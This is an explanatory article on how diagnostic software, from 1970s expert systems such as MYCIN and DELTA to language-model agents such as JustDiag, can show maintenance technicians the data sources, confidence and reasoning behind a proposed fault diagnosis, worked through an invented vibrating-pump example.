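# Explaining AI Diagnoses to Maintenance Technicians: Data Sources, Confidence and Faithfulness

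## What a technician needs to know about a proposed diagnosis

Machine diagnosis means finding out why a machine behaves abnormally. Technicians listen to the machine, touch it, take measurements, and recall earlier breakdowns. To help them, engineers in the 1980s wrote expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules and can show the user the reasoning behind a conclusion. Current systems also use streams of sensor readings and, with language models, manuals and repair records.

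Whatever data it uses, diagnostic software gives the technician a proposal, and the technician still has to go to the machine, choose which cover to take off and answer for the result. Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues argue in *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2023) that the effectiveness of a maintenance system depends much less on the accuracy of its alarms than on what people do about them. An explanation is therefore useful to a technician to the extent that it helps them choose what to do next.

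### An example: the vibrating pump

In an invented example, an electric motor drives a water pump at 1,770 revolutions per minute, or 29.5 turns a second. The pump has started to vibrate, and a monitoring screen shows a 70% probability of a bearing outer-race defect, 17% of misalignment and 13% of cavitation.

The bearing holds the turning shaft. It has two steel rings with balls or rollers between them, and the outer ring, or outer race, stays still in the housing. If a pit or crack forms in its track, each ball knocks as it rolls over the spot. Misalignment means the motor and pump shafts are not in a straight line, so the coupling between them flexes with every turn and pushes on the bearings. Cavitation occurs where the pressure inside the pump drops so low that the water turns to vapour bubbles. As the pressure rises again, the bubbles collapse with a rattle and slowly wear away the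 metal.

The remedies have little in common. A damaged bearing needs replacing, and misaligned shafts need realigning. Cavitation usually requires work on the inlet side, such as cleaning a clogged strainer or opening a valve.

### Symptoms, faults and hypotheses

A symptom is something that a person or a sensor can observe, such as noise, vibration or reduced output. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) vocabulary *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machines* (2012, confirmed in 2023) distinguishes between faults and failures, which everyday speech mixes up. A fault is a condition in which a component degrades or behaves abnormally, and a failure is the event that ends the machine's ability to do its job. A pump that still moves water may have a fault, but it has not failed.

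A failure mode is the form that the damage or malfunction takes, and a root cause is what brought it about. *Plant Memory* (Raj, 2026) describes a system that extracts failure knowledge from a plant's work orders and stores the two separately. Bearing wear, belt slippage and seal leakage are failure modes in this scheme, while misalignment and cavitation are root causes. The pump's screen mixes the two. Its figures add up to 100%, which implies that only one of the three candidates can be correct, but misaligned shafts load the bearings and can ruin them. The technician may therefore be looking at both a bearing defect and the misalignment that produced it, in which case a new bearing will also fail unless the shafts are realigned.

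Each line on the screen is a diagnostic hypothesis, a proposed cause that no check on the machine has yet confirmed. A confirming check is an observation whose result depends on whether the hypothesis is true. Measuring the alignment of the stopped shafts would test for misalignment, and comparing the inlet pressure with the minimum in the pump's data sheet would test for cavitation. Rechecking the overall vibration level would not distinguish the three faults, because all of them raise it. Some assistants ask for such checks. In *JFTA-Bench* (2026), a test of language models on fault trees (diagrams that break a malfunction down into possible causes), the assistant asks a simulated user whether a given fault exists. The benchmark's instructions make the user's replies vague, as replies from a real shop floor often are.

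### From the alarm to the recorded finding

In ISO's final draft *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machine systems* (2025), the process starts when a reading departs from its baseline and a comparison with preset criteria raises an alarm. The next step is diagnostics, the search for a cause, so that people can choose a corrective action. Pashami and colleagues divide diagnostics more finely. Anomaly detection finds unusual behaviour, fault detection determines whether it is a problem, fault isolation locates the component, and fault identification estimates the severity. The pump's percentages belong to fault isolation, so "outer-race defect 70%" does not indicate the size of the defect, although a reader could easily take it to mean a badly worn bearing.

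The diagnosis is followed by a confirming check, the repair, a test run and a written finding. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends separate records for the diagnosis, the proposed change, the authorised action and the verified recovery, because completing an action does not show that it worked. It also allows an agent to name a test that would distinguish between possible causes, while a human administrator keeps responsibility for the intervention. Both points apply to the pump. Replacing the bearing isn't a confirmed repair until the pump runs smoothly under its normal load. Even a smooth run leaves some doubt about the cause, because whoever changes the bearing will probably also realign the shafts during reassembly, which could itself have fixed the fault.

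Plants often finish a repair without recording what the technician found. Raj reports that the fields for symptom, root cause and action taken are usually empty in maintenance work orders. At the rice-processing plant that prompted the project, one elevator had three work orders in a month (a bearing change, a sprocket change and "general maintenance"), and nothing in the records linked them as one recurring problem. A later diagnosis that draws on those records will lack the same information.

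False alarms and missed faults have different consequences. If a technician replaces a good bearing, the plant pays for the part and the stoppage, and, as Pashami and colleagues point out, the impending failure still happens. If everyone misses the fault, the damage grows until the pump stops. Designers choose how to balance these errors before any technician sees an alarm. For example, the prompt in *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) instructs a language model to report a fault once it is "fairly certain" and then not to "delay too long". Technicians need to know about that instruction to judge how much evidence is behind an alarm.

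Acting on a wrong diagnosis can put people in danger. A technician checking for cavitation may keep the pump running and stand beside it while adjusting valves, which is dangerous if the bearing is about to seize. Opening the casing is also dangerous if the pump still holds pressure or hot liquid. A hypothesis with a 13% figure can therefore deserve to be checked first when acting on the wrong hypothesis could hurt somebody.

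### Three kinds of system

Rules and equipment models state engineering knowledge explicitly. A rule for the pump might link strong vibration at twice the running speed, here 59 cycles a second, to misalignment. An equipment model calculates how a healthy pump should behave at a given speed and flow, and compares the result with the measurements. According to Pashami and colleagues, such methods are highly reliable but take a great deal of skilled labour. These methods also tend to identify the fault without saying what to do about it. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for maintenance advice, assumes that expert-written rules already detect faults well, but that choosing the inspection or repair after a rule has fired still depends on scarce experience with the particular machine.

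Classifiers trained on sensor data learn their criteria from recordings with known faults, which engineers supply. The training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Rotating Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (Tang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that classify hand-designed features of the signal from deep networks, which are harder to follow because they derive their own features. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Cummins, Sommers and colleagues, 2024) describes anomaly detection as a yes-or-no decision and fault diagnosis as a choice among several classes. The usual classifier can choose only among the classes it was given. If it has three, it must divide 100% among them, even when the real fault is something else, such as a loose foundation bolt. The pump's screen looks like the output of such a classifier,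 though a rule system with weighted scores could produce the same three lines.

Language-model assistants answer maintenance questions in text, usually after retrieving manuals, records or the output of other tools. Some also receive a diagnosis from a specialist model, which is trained for one diagnostic task, and can pass that diagnosis on or overrule it. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested this arrangement with seven language models on 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant. The language models named the right class 64.67% of the time from the process data alone and 77.43% of the time when given the specialist's answer, but the specialist by itself reached 83.33%. The main problem was that the language models did not accept the specialist's correction in 140 of the 295 cases where it could have corrected them. Kim did not test the arrangement in a working plant,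 and chose a specialist that made enough mistakes to study. The result still gives a technician reason to ask whether the diagnosis in an assistant's answer is the specialist's or the assistant's own.

### Where from, which data, how sure

An explanation can answer three questions about a hypothesis, and an answer to one of them leaves the others open.

Source traceability lets a technician follow a proposed diagnosis back to the specific readings, documents and processing steps behind it. For the pump, that would mean identifying the sensor, the time of the recording and the program that processed it. *IndustryAssetEQA* (Shyalika, Patel and Sheth, 2026) lists poor traceability among the recurring faults of language-model maintenance assistants, which rarely cite the time window, sensors or maintenance records behind an answer.

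A technician needs to know which data the diagnosis relied on. A complete record of the inputs can include an hour of vibration, temperature and flow readings when only a narrow band of the vibration signal affected the result. Feature attribution gives each input a score that estimates how much it affected the model's output. Tang and colleagues caution that these scores show what the model relied on but do not prove what caused the fault. For example, a model can rely heavily on a signal from a loose sensor.

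A technician needs to know the system's confidence level, which is its stated probability or grade that a hypothesis is correct. The number alone does not show how much evidence supports the hypothesis. In Raj's system, a root cause with 70% of the weight gets the grade "high" if at least three past events support it, and "low (sparse evidence)" if fewer do.

When Shyalika and colleagues added components to an assistant one at a time, they similarly found that it could get better at grounding its answers in evidence without getting better at predicting risk. With GPT-4o-mini, a small, older language model, requiring the assistant to cite its sources helped raise its grounding score from 0.47 to 0.83. Its score for predicting whether an intervention would raise or lower the risk of failure stayed at 0.45, close to chance, until the researchers connected a separate risk model. *Can LLM Agents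 Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026), which has language models diagnose a simulated espresso machine, scores the soundness of the reasoning separately from the diagnosis because either can be right when the other is wrong. An explanation may also convince its reader without describing what actually produced the output.

The pump's screen answers only the question about confidence, and that one barely. It omits:

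- the sensor, the time of the recording, and the pump's load at that moment;
- the kind of system that produced the figures, and whether a language model changed them;
- the readings that favoured the bearing, and any that counted against it;
- how often earlier diagnoses at 70% turned out to be right;
- whether the system could have named any fault outside these three;
- whether two of the faults may be present together;
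- the severity of the defect, and whether the pump can safely keep running;
- the check that would tell the three hypotheses apart.

### What other readers need

Technicians mostly need to understand the machine rather than the AI model, which is mostly the concern of data scientists. TU Dresden's *Comparison of projects on industrial fault diagnosis* makes this distinction between the university's own projects. One project highlights the parts of an image that a neural network used when inspecting chocolate bars, which helps people understand the algorithm. Another shows operators the causal relations in a packaging line, which helps them understand the production process.

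Feature attribution can help data scientists find flaws in a model. Pashami and colleagues give the example of a fault that occurred only in winter during the year of data collection, so the model came to depend on outdoor temperature and could miss the same fault in summer. They argue that on the shop floor, however, attribution meets none of the needs they list for decision support, which include judging severity and planning a complex repair. This is a little overstated, since Tang and colleagues write that engineers on site want to know which signs the model relied on and whether those signs fit the physics of the fault. Engineers can make that comparison when an attribution is expressed as a known bearing frequency, but not when it is a ranking of abstract features.

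Interviews from a sleep laboratory suggest the same, though they involved a small group from another trade. In *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks*, eight of ten technicians wanted explanations grounded in clinical practice, which they could check against their training manuals. Without such explanations, they said, reviewing the software's answer was no different from doing the whole task again.

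A manager deciding whether to stop the pump tonight or at the weekend needs the likely cost of each choice more than an explanation of the vibration signal. An accident investigator has to reconstruct what happened. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft transparency standard, since issued as IEEE 7001-2021, that sets different requirements for different groups. Its levels for users of robots include a function that answers "why did you just do that?" For investigators, the levels start with a recording device, then add time-stamped logs of sensor inputs, commands and outputs, then the robot's decisions, and then the reasons for them. After an injury at the pump, an investigator would need to know exactly what the screen displayed when the technician opened the casing, even if the plant has since retrained the model.

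## Tracing a diagnosis back to its data

A technician who doubts the pump's 70% figure may want to know how the software produced it. A sensor made a recording, a program filtered it, and a classifier turned the result into percentages. Computer scientists call a record of these steps provenance.

*PROV-DM* (2013), from the web standards body W3C (World Wide Web Consortium), sets out a way to record provenance for any subject. Its examples include a painting and a second-hand car.

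### Entities, activities and agents

In this model, an entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a printed manual or a machine. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent has some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a running program.

For the pump, the raw vibration recording is an entity. Filtering is an activity that uses the recording and generates a new entity, the filtered signal. Classification uses the filtered signal and generates the three percentages. The agents include the monitoring program, the person who calibrated the sensor and the engineer who approved the classifier. W3C calls the link from a product back to its source a derivation. A technician can start at the percentages and follow the derivations back to the sensor.

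Under the definitions, usage begins at a particular moment, and an entity cannot affect an activity before then. If the classifier ran at 09:15, a note that an operator typed at 09:40 did not affect the diagnosis, even if the screen shows the two side by side.

W3C also lets one physical object count as several entities. When somebody drives a car from Boston to Cambridge, "car in Boston" and "car in Cambridge" can be separate entities with separate histories. The pump before its last overhaul and the pump after it can be separate in the same way. An old vibration recording then belongs to a pump with a different bearing, and software that compares old and new recordings can allow for that.

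### The full trace for the pump

Suppose that the classifier worked from vibration alone, and that a language-model assistant then looked up a manual and an old work order to explain the result. An invented trace of both steps could look like this:

| Item | Entry | What the technician can check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Accelerometer A-112, on the pump's drive-end bearing housing | Whether the reading comes from the suspected bearing |
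| Calibration | 12 March 2026 | Whether the sensor was due for recalibration |
| Time window | 6 October 2026, 09:14:00 to 09:14:10 | Whether the pump was under its normal load |
| Filtering | Kept 2,000 to 8,000 cycles a second, then measured how often knocks repeat | Which signs of a fault the filter removed |
| Model version | Fault classifier 3.2 | Whether the plant's experience with the classifier comes from this version |
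| Manual | Pump manual, revision D | Whether this is the current revision |
| Manual applies to | Serial numbers from 5000 upwards | Whether it covers this pump, number 4871 |
| Work order | 48213, 3 February 2026, "bearing replaced" | Which of the pump's bearings the job concerned |
| Work order applies to | Pump number 4871 | Whether it concerns this pump or a similar one |

The filter suits finding bearing damage, because each knock makes the housing ring at a high pitch. But misalignment typically shows as vibration at 59 cycles a second, and the filter discarded everything below 2,000. The classifier therefore gave misalignment 17% without any direct measurement of its best-known sign. A technician who knows this has good reason to measure the alignment before ordering a bearing.

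The trace also shows that the assistant consulted the wrong manual, which the technician could not have seen if the trace had named only "pump manual". Suppose the newer pumps have nine balls in this bearing and the older ones have eight. At this speed, a defect in the outer race causes about 106 knocks a second with nine balls and about 94 with eight. If the recording contains 94 knocks a second, the assistant will compare that with 106 and may tell the technician that the recording is evidence against a bearing defect, even though a defect in this pump would produce that rate.

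Nobody needs to see all nine rows for every alarm. W3C lets each application choose its level of detail, and a single derivation can be expanded to show the activity, usage and generation behind it. A screen could therefore show "from sensor A-112, 09:14" and display the rest on request.

### Available, used and supporting

When an assistant lists the "sources" of a diagnosis, the word may mean data that was available to the system, data that the system used, or data that supports the conclusion.

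A system may have access to data that it never uses. Suppose the plant's oil database holds an analysis that found metal particles from the pump's bearing, but the assistant searched only for vibration reports. The oil analysis is good evidence of wear, yet it had no effect on the diagnosis. If the screen lists the oil database as a source merely because the assistant is connected to it, the technician will wrongly assume that the diagnosis takes the oil analysis into account.

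A system may also use data that does not support its conclusion. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint while making a picture but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint, but people would not normally say that the picture derives from it. Similarly, an assistant may retrieve a work order that reads "general maintenance", process it and find nothing relevant to the bearing. W3C concludes that a chain of usage and generation is necessary for a derivation but not sufficient, because the earlier thing must also have influenced the later one. The standard does not specify how to establish that influence.

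Data can influence a diagnosis without supporting it. For example, the rattle of a loose sensor may push the classifier towards diagnosing a bearing defect. Other data may count against the diagnosis, and a plain list of sources doesn't show which data support it and which don't.

Software can automatically log which databases it could reach and which files it opened. But whether a reading supports a diagnosis depends on how the machine works, so a person or another program has to write out the argument linking the two.

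### How JustDiag records an argument

*JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps such a written argument. The system uses a group of language-model agents to diagnose failures in data centres. Some agents specialise in one area, such as storage or networks, and a coordinating agent decides what they should investigate.

The smallest unit is an evidence record, which has four parts:

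*e* = ⟨id, source, span, desc⟩

The source is the measurement or tool output, the span is the relevant part of it, and the description is the observation in words. For the pump, a record could be ⟨E1, accelerometer A-112, 09:14:00 to 09:14:10, "about 94 knocks a second"⟩.

The experts derive findings from evidence, and findings support or contradict hypotheses. A finding for the pump might be that the knocks match an outer-race defect in an eight-ball bearing. The system stores the finding with its evidence, the agent that produced it and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Keeping evidence and findings separate lets a technician accept one and reject the other. For instance, the 94 knocks may be real but come from another machine on the same base plate.

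To compare hypotheses, the system breaks each one into claims that the experts can test. Each verdict on a claim is "supports", "contradicts" or "insufficient", and comes with a confidence score and a reason. The three candidates for the pump could produce one verdict each:

- The bearing hypothesis implies knocks at the outer-race rate. The recording contains them, so the verdict is "supports".
- The misalignment hypothesis implies strong vibration at 59 cycles a second. If the unfiltered recording shows nothing unusual there, the verdict is "contradicts".
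- The cavitation hypothesis implies low pressure at the inlet. If the pump has no pressure sensor there, the verdict is "insufficient".

Without the "insufficient" verdict, a system could easily treat the missing pressure reading as a reason to rule cavitation out.

The coordinating agent ranks the hypotheses by adding up the supporting verdicts and subtracting the contradicting ones:

Score(*h*) = Σ (Sup − Con), summed over the claims of hypothesis *h*

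Each verdict counts as its confidence multiplied by a weight of 1.5 for a high-priority claim, 1.0 for a medium one and 0.75 for a low one. A "supports" verdict with confidence 0.8 on a high-priority claim adds 1.2 points. Bi and colleagues stress that the score ranks explanations and does not estimate a probability. The score grows with the number of verdicts. In one incident a single claim contributed 23.85 points, which takes at least 16 verdicts because each can add at most 1.5. Experts can therefore raise a score by rereading the same readings, without finding anything new.

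An investigation can end in four states:

- **Resolved:** the leading hypothesis has strong support, the experts have examined enough of its claims, no serious conflict remains, and no evidence is missing that would separate it from its rivals.
- **Provisionally resolved:** one explanation is clearly ahead, with minor ambiguity.
- **Need more evidence:** the case is still open, and a useful check remains.
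- **Stalled:** the system cannot responsibly settle the case, and further checks offer little prospect of progress.

The pump would be in the "need more evidence" state as long as a technician could still fit a gauge to the inlet. A stalled case also produces a report that lists the leading hypothesis, the remaining alternatives, the conflicts and the recommended checks.

Under the rule about examining enough claims, a claim counts as examined once it has any verdict, including "insufficient". Full coverage therefore means that the experts considered every claim, though they may not have settled all of them.

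### The test on 66 incidents

Bi and colleagues ran JustDiag on 66 real incidents from a very large data centre and compared it with a version without the justification controls.

| Measure | Without the controls | JustDiag |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome score (quality of the diagnosis) | 51.0 | 57.7 |
| Process score (quality of the recorded argument) | 44.0 | 50.5 |
| Incidents completed | 65 of 66 | 62 of 66 |
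| Average time per incident | 316 seconds | 457 seconds |

Completed incidents are those that ended as resolved or provisionally resolved. Three of the incidents that JustDiag did not complete ended as stalled. Bi and colleagues regard this as a strength, because the system left cases open when the evidence did not justify closing them.

These were computing incidents, so the results give little direct evidence about pumps. A language model, GPT-5.4, gave both scores. For the outcome score, it compared each diagnosis with an account by the data centre's engineers, which Bi and colleagues call a "silver" reference because many incidents have no fully established cause. The average gain of 6.7 points in the outcome score looks modest beside a standard deviation of about 20 points across incidents. The process score is also limited because it rewards a system for exporting the kind of record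 that JustDiag was built to export. Two earlier systems without such records scored below 10 on it, but Bi and colleagues caution that this does not prove those systems' diagnoses implausible.

A smaller experiment on ten incidents is more relevant to traceability. When the researchers removed the mechanism that ties findings to evidence, the process score fell from 53.8 to 35.4, but the outcome score fell only from 53.6 to 49.1. Ten incidents are too few for a firm estimate, but an assistant without links to the evidence can apparently give answers that look almost as good, so a technician could not tell from the answers alone that the links were missing.

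In one incident, a flood of connections overwhelmed a server and slowed its disks. Without its controls, JustDiag attributed the fault to the disks and marked the case resolved. With them, it favoured the connection flood, agreeing with the engineers, but marked the case stalled because one check was still missing.

In the other incident, JustDiag itself seems to have mistaken a consequence for the cause. The engineers attributed an overload to a burst of incoming traffic, while JustDiag attributed it to disk writes and marked the case resolved. Its record had a verdict on every claim of the winning hypothesis and no important conflicts, and Bi and colleagues present it as an example of clean closure. But the system had viewed only 20 of the 53 available measurements, and it compared disk writes, processor load and memory swapping as hypotheses, but not incoming traffic. A record can therefore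 be complete and consistent even when the right cause was never among the hypotheses.

### Standards for diagnostic data and reports

Plants buy sensors, monitoring software and diagnostic programs from different manufacturers. If those programs cannot exchange their records, the trace stops at the boundary between one product and the next. Several standards address this problem.

ISO 13374 covers software that processes, communicates and presents machine condition data. Part 1 (2003) gives general guidelines. Part 2 (2007) requires an information model, which defines the kinds of data and how they relate, and a processing model, which defines the steps that turn data into results. Part 3 (2012) sets requirements for communication between systems. ISO confirmed Part 1 as current in 2025 and Part 3 in 2023, and last confirmed Part 2 in 2021.

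ISO 13379-1 deals with diagnosis itself. ISO published the second edition in October 2025, replacing the 2012 edition. The standard groups the data for a diagnosis into condition monitoring data, data about the machine, and maintenance data and events. In the pump's trace, these would be the vibration recording, the bearing type and the February work order. Within the monitoring data, the standard separates measurements, symptoms and faults, much as JustDiag separates evidence from findings and hypotheses.

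The 2025 edition also has a section on determining a confidence factor and an annex with an example of a diagnostic report. The annex is informative, which in a standard means it offers guidance but sets no requirements. A plant that wants the calibration date and serial number in every report is better off asking for them explicitly when it buys the software.

IEEE's *Standard for Artificial Intelligence Exchange and Service Tie to All Test Environments* (2011), also known as IEEE 1232-2010 or AI-ESTATE, defines how diagnostic reasoners exchange diagnostic knowledge and how other software controls them. These reasoners are programs that infer faults from test results. The standard's formats cover fault trees and Bayesian networks, which link causes and symptoms by probabilities. Another format holds the state of a diagnosis in progress, so a technician could in principle move a half-finished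 diagnosis to another program without repeating the tests.

IEEE made this standard inactive in March 2021, under a procedure for standards that have gone ten years without revision. But the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) still lists the same text as a published international standard, *Artificial Intelligence Exchange and Service Tie to All Test Environments (AI-ESTATE)* (2012). In November 2024, IEEE approved a project to write a replacement, *Standard for System Diagnostic Data and Services*, whose title no longer mentions artificial intelligence.

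A shared format lets a program read the pump's trace without guessing what each field means. It does nothing to correct a false entry.

### Errors in the source data

If an electrician swaps the cables for the pump and motor bearings, the channel called "pump bearing" will carry the motor bearing's signal. The software will still open the right file, apply the right filter and record the right model version, but the label will be wrong, and the technician could replace a sound bearing. With the machine stopped, a light tap on the pump's bearing housing would reveal the swap, because the wrong channel would respond. A history of the sensor list also helps, and W3C's model supports this by allowing provenance records to have their own provenance. If someone replaces a sensor without updating the list, the trace will show the old sensor's calibration date.

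Clock drift can make events appear in the wrong order. A clock that loses two seconds a day is a minute behind after a month. Suppose the pressure at a pump's inlet drops at 09:14:00 and the vibration rises 20 seconds later, as it might with cavitation. A vibration recorder that is a minute behind will stamp the rise 09:13:20. The vibration then appears to have started before the pressure changed, and cavitation looks unlikely. JustDiag's diagnosis of the connection flood also relied on the order of events, because the claim worth 23.85 points was that the connections rose before the load did. Engineers can measure the offset between two recorders from an event that both capture, such as a motor start.

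Copied work orders make one observation look like several. A technician in a hurry may paste the text of the last job into the next one, and after two copies the database holds three reports of an outer-race defect that somebody saw once. This could defeat a safeguard such as Raj's minimum of three past events for a "high" grade. Software can look for identical wording, but short entries such as "bearing noisy, replaced" may match because the same thing happened twice. If the work-order system recorded which entry each copy came from, the diagnostic software could count the three as one.

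The most damaging gap may be in repair records that name the replaced part but not the confirmed fault. "Bearing replaced" does not show whether the old bearing was damaged. A classifier trained with these records as labels learns to predict which parts technicians replace. Once technicians follow its advice, the error can reinforce itself, because each bearing they replace becomes another training example of a bearing fault.

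Filling in forms more carefully will solve only part of this problem. *Automated Failure Diagnosis in Aviation Maintenance Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* points out that maintenance crews often do not yet know the relevant facts when they fill in the repair card. They also write their findings as free text, which software has trouble interpreting. The paper proposes a model that suggests the failure description from maintenance and usage data. In a preliminary study on the main wheel of the Dutch air force's F-16, diagnostic accuracy rose from 60% to 69%. Any such figure depends on the quality of the findings used as correct answers, and incomplete cards are a poor source of those findings.

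A plant can instead keep the work order open until someone has examined the removed part, and give the result a separate field that allows "not examined" as an answer. If the workshop takes the pump's old bearing apart and finds a smooth track, the entry should read "bearing replaced, no defect found", and the plant should record the diagnosis of an outer-race defect as wrong.

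## Diagnoses derived from rules and equipment models

A program that uses rules or an equipment model reaches its diagnosis in explicit steps. If it stores those steps, it can show the technician the ones it actually followed from the observations to the proposed fault.

### "Why" and "how" in MYCIN

MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, set the pattern for such explanations. It identified the bacteria causing an infection and recommended drugs, using if-then rules that its developers had collected from physicians. It worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It looked for rules that could identify one, then tried to establish whether their conditions were met, asking the user for facts along the way.

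*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the user types WHY, MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists three conditions of the rule that it has already established, then the condition it is asking about and the conclusion that would follow. When the user types WHY again, MYCIN moves up a level and explains that the category will help identify the organism.

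HOW works in the opposite direction. When the user asks how MYCIN established the organism's oxygen needs, the program names the rule it used. When the user asks about a laboratory stain result, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the user answered. The same distinction would help a technician check a doubtful fact, by looking at the rule if the program derived the fact and at the machine again if somebody typed it in.

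MYCIN answers questions from a history tree, which records every goal, the rules MYCIN tried for that goal, and why any of them failed. It can therefore also explain why it did not reach a different conclusion.

### A repair aid for locomotives

General Electric applied the same approach to railway repair shops. Denver Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Maintenance*, the proceedings of a 1983 workshop, describes DELTA, the Diesel Electric Locomotive Troubleshooting Aid. DELTA had about 530 rules, which captured part of what one senior field service engineer knew. Roughly 330 dealt with faults and repairs, and the rest ran a help system that could show drawings and video of the parts. Mechanics could respond to the program's questions by pressing single keys, including "Unknown" and "Why?". The company delivered the first field version, CATS-1, in July 1983.

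One of DELTA's rules concludes that the fuel system is faulty if four conditions hold:

- the engine is idling;
- the fuel pressure is below 38 pounds per square inch;
- the mechanic read the pressure from the locomotive's own gauge;
- that gauge is accurate.

Another rule checks the last condition by having the mechanic attach a gauge known to be good and compare the readings. A mechanic who wonders why the job needs a second gauge can trace the rules back and see that the comparison tests the first gauge, which must be accurate before the program can diagnose a fuel system fault. DELTA could detect a faulty gauge this way because an engineer had thought to write a rule for it.

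DELTA's developers called the early results promising but gave no figures. They planned six months of field tests and an expansion to about 1,200 rules. In a later presentation, Bonissone, one of the developers, described a General Electric service that monitors locomotives remotely and combines rules with comparisons to past cases. An explanation from such a system also has to show the past case used for comparison.

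### How to read a fault tree

A fault tree has the malfunction at the top, and gates connect each event to its possible causes below. Under an OR gate, any one of the lower events is enough to cause the upper one, while under an AND gate, all of them must occur.

Suppose the pump's motor has a main and a backup supply, and a contactor (an electrically operated switch) connects it to whichever is live. A small tree for a motor that will not start could look like this:

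- **Shaft does not turn** (OR)
  - Motor has failed
  - No voltage at the motor terminals (OR)
    - Contactor has failed
    - No supply voltage (AND)
      - Main supply is dead
      - Backup supply is dead

A technician starts at the top of the tree and uses checks to rule out branches. If there is supply voltage at the contactor, the lowest branch is ruled out, which leaves the contactor and the motor. The path from the top to either of them explains why it is a candidate.

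An OR gate allows several causes at once, so finding a failed contactor does not rule out a failed motor. Engineers also use the tree to find minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that produce the malfunction. In this tree, these are a failed motor, a failed contactor, and the loss of both supplies. The tree covers only the causes its author thought of, and it has no branch for a jammed pump.

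### Conflicts and diagnoses

To build an equipment model, engineers describe how each part behaves when it works and how the parts connect. They do not have to list the malfunctions in advance. When the model's prediction does not match the observations, the software works out which failures could explain the mismatch. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, and de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, developed the method independently.

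Reiter writes SD for the description of the system, OBS for the observations, and AB(*c*) for "component *c* is abnormal". The symbol ¬ means "not". A conflict set is a set of components {*c*₁, …, *c*ₖ} for which

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(*c*₁), …, ¬AB(*c*ₖ)} is inconsistent.

In other words, these components cannot all be working, given what the technician has observed.

A diagnosis is a set of components whose failure would remove every contradiction, and it is minimal, meaning that every member is needed. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. A hitting set contains at least one member of every conflict set.

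### The motor that does not turn

A model of the contactor and the motor needs two statements, assuming somebody has pressed the start button:

- If the contactor works and there is supply voltage, there is voltage at the motor terminals.
- If the motor works and there is voltage at its terminals, the shaft turns.

The technician finds supply voltage, but the shaft is not turning. If the contactor and motor both worked, the shaft would turn, so the conflict set is {contactor, motor}. The minimal hitting sets are {contactor} and {motor}, because the failure of either part alone would explain the stopped shaft.

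The technician then tests the motor terminals and finds voltage. A working motor would turn the shaft with that voltage, whatever the state of the contactor. The motor alone is therefore a conflict set, and {motor} is the only diagnosis left.

| New observation | Conflict set | Remaining diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage present, shaft not turning | {contactor, motor} | {contactor}, {motor} |
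| Voltage present at the motor terminals | {motor} | {motor} |

The software can now state which observation ruled out the contactor: "A contactor fault alone cannot explain the stopped shaft, because there is voltage at the motor terminals." A technician who doubts this can check it by repeating one voltage measurement.

If there had been no voltage at the terminals, the new conflict set would have been {contactor}. The diagnosis would then be a faulty contactor, but the motor would still be untested, and fitting a new contactor might reveal a second fault.

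### When a normal reading eliminates a candidate

De Kleer and Williams use a slightly larger example to show that a normal reading can also narrow the search. Multipliers M1 and M2 feed adder A1, and multipliers M2 and M3 feed adder A2. For the chosen inputs, each multiplier should produce 6 and each adder 12. A1 produces 10, and A2 produces the correct 12.

The wrong output gives the conflict set {A1, M1, M2}. M2 can't be the only faulty part, because it would have to produce 4 to bring A1's total down to 10, and A2 would then also produce 10. A2 actually produces 12, which gives a second conflict set, {A1, A2, M1, M3}. That leaves four diagnoses: {A1}, {M1}, {A2, M2} and {M2, M3}. In the last one, for example, M2 could be producing 4 and M3 producing 8, which would keep A2's total at 12.

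The program, called the General Diagnostic Engine, next recommends measuring M1's output. If it is 4, the only minimal diagnosis is {M1}. A reading of 6 rules out {M1} and leaves the other three diagnoses. The program uses the parts' failure probabilities to choose the measurement that should leave the least uncertainty.

### When the derivation is correct and the diagnosis is wrong

Such explanations are largely faithful by construction, because they report the same steps that produced the diagnosis, but this depends on how the software produces the text. MYCIN assembled its English from templates for the 60 or so building blocks of its rules, so editing a rule automatically updated its explanation. Scott and colleagues also describe storing a written description with each rule. If an engineer then changes the rule but forgets to update the description, the explanation becomes false. MYCIN's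 programmers had also built their own knowledge of how it applied rules into the explanation software, so a change in how it applied them could have made some answers wrong.

The reported steps may also be correct while the list of diagnoses is incomplete. Smith and Wilkerson co-wrote a correction showing that Reiter's published algorithm can miss some diagnoses and giving a revised version with a proof. A technician using the original algorithm could have checked every step on the screen without learning that a diagnosis was missing.

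A trace of rules usually leaves out the reasons for the rules. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey describes finding this problem when he used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could display the rule, but it had no record that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. It also tried competing rules in the order in which people had entered them, so there was often no medical reason for the order of its questions. Similarly, without the reason for DELTA's limit of 38 pounds per square inch, a mechanic cannot tell whether the limit applies to a modified engine.

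Errors in the equipment model are more serious. De Kleer and Williams state that troubleshooting assumes the model is correct, so every mismatch counts as a fault in some part. Suppose a stone has jammed the pump. The motor terminals have voltage but the shaft does not turn, so the two-component model gives {motor}. This follows from the model, but the motor is fine. If the model had included the pump, the conflict set would have been {motor, pump}. The technician could then have isolated the power, uncoupled the pump and tried to turn each shaft by hand.

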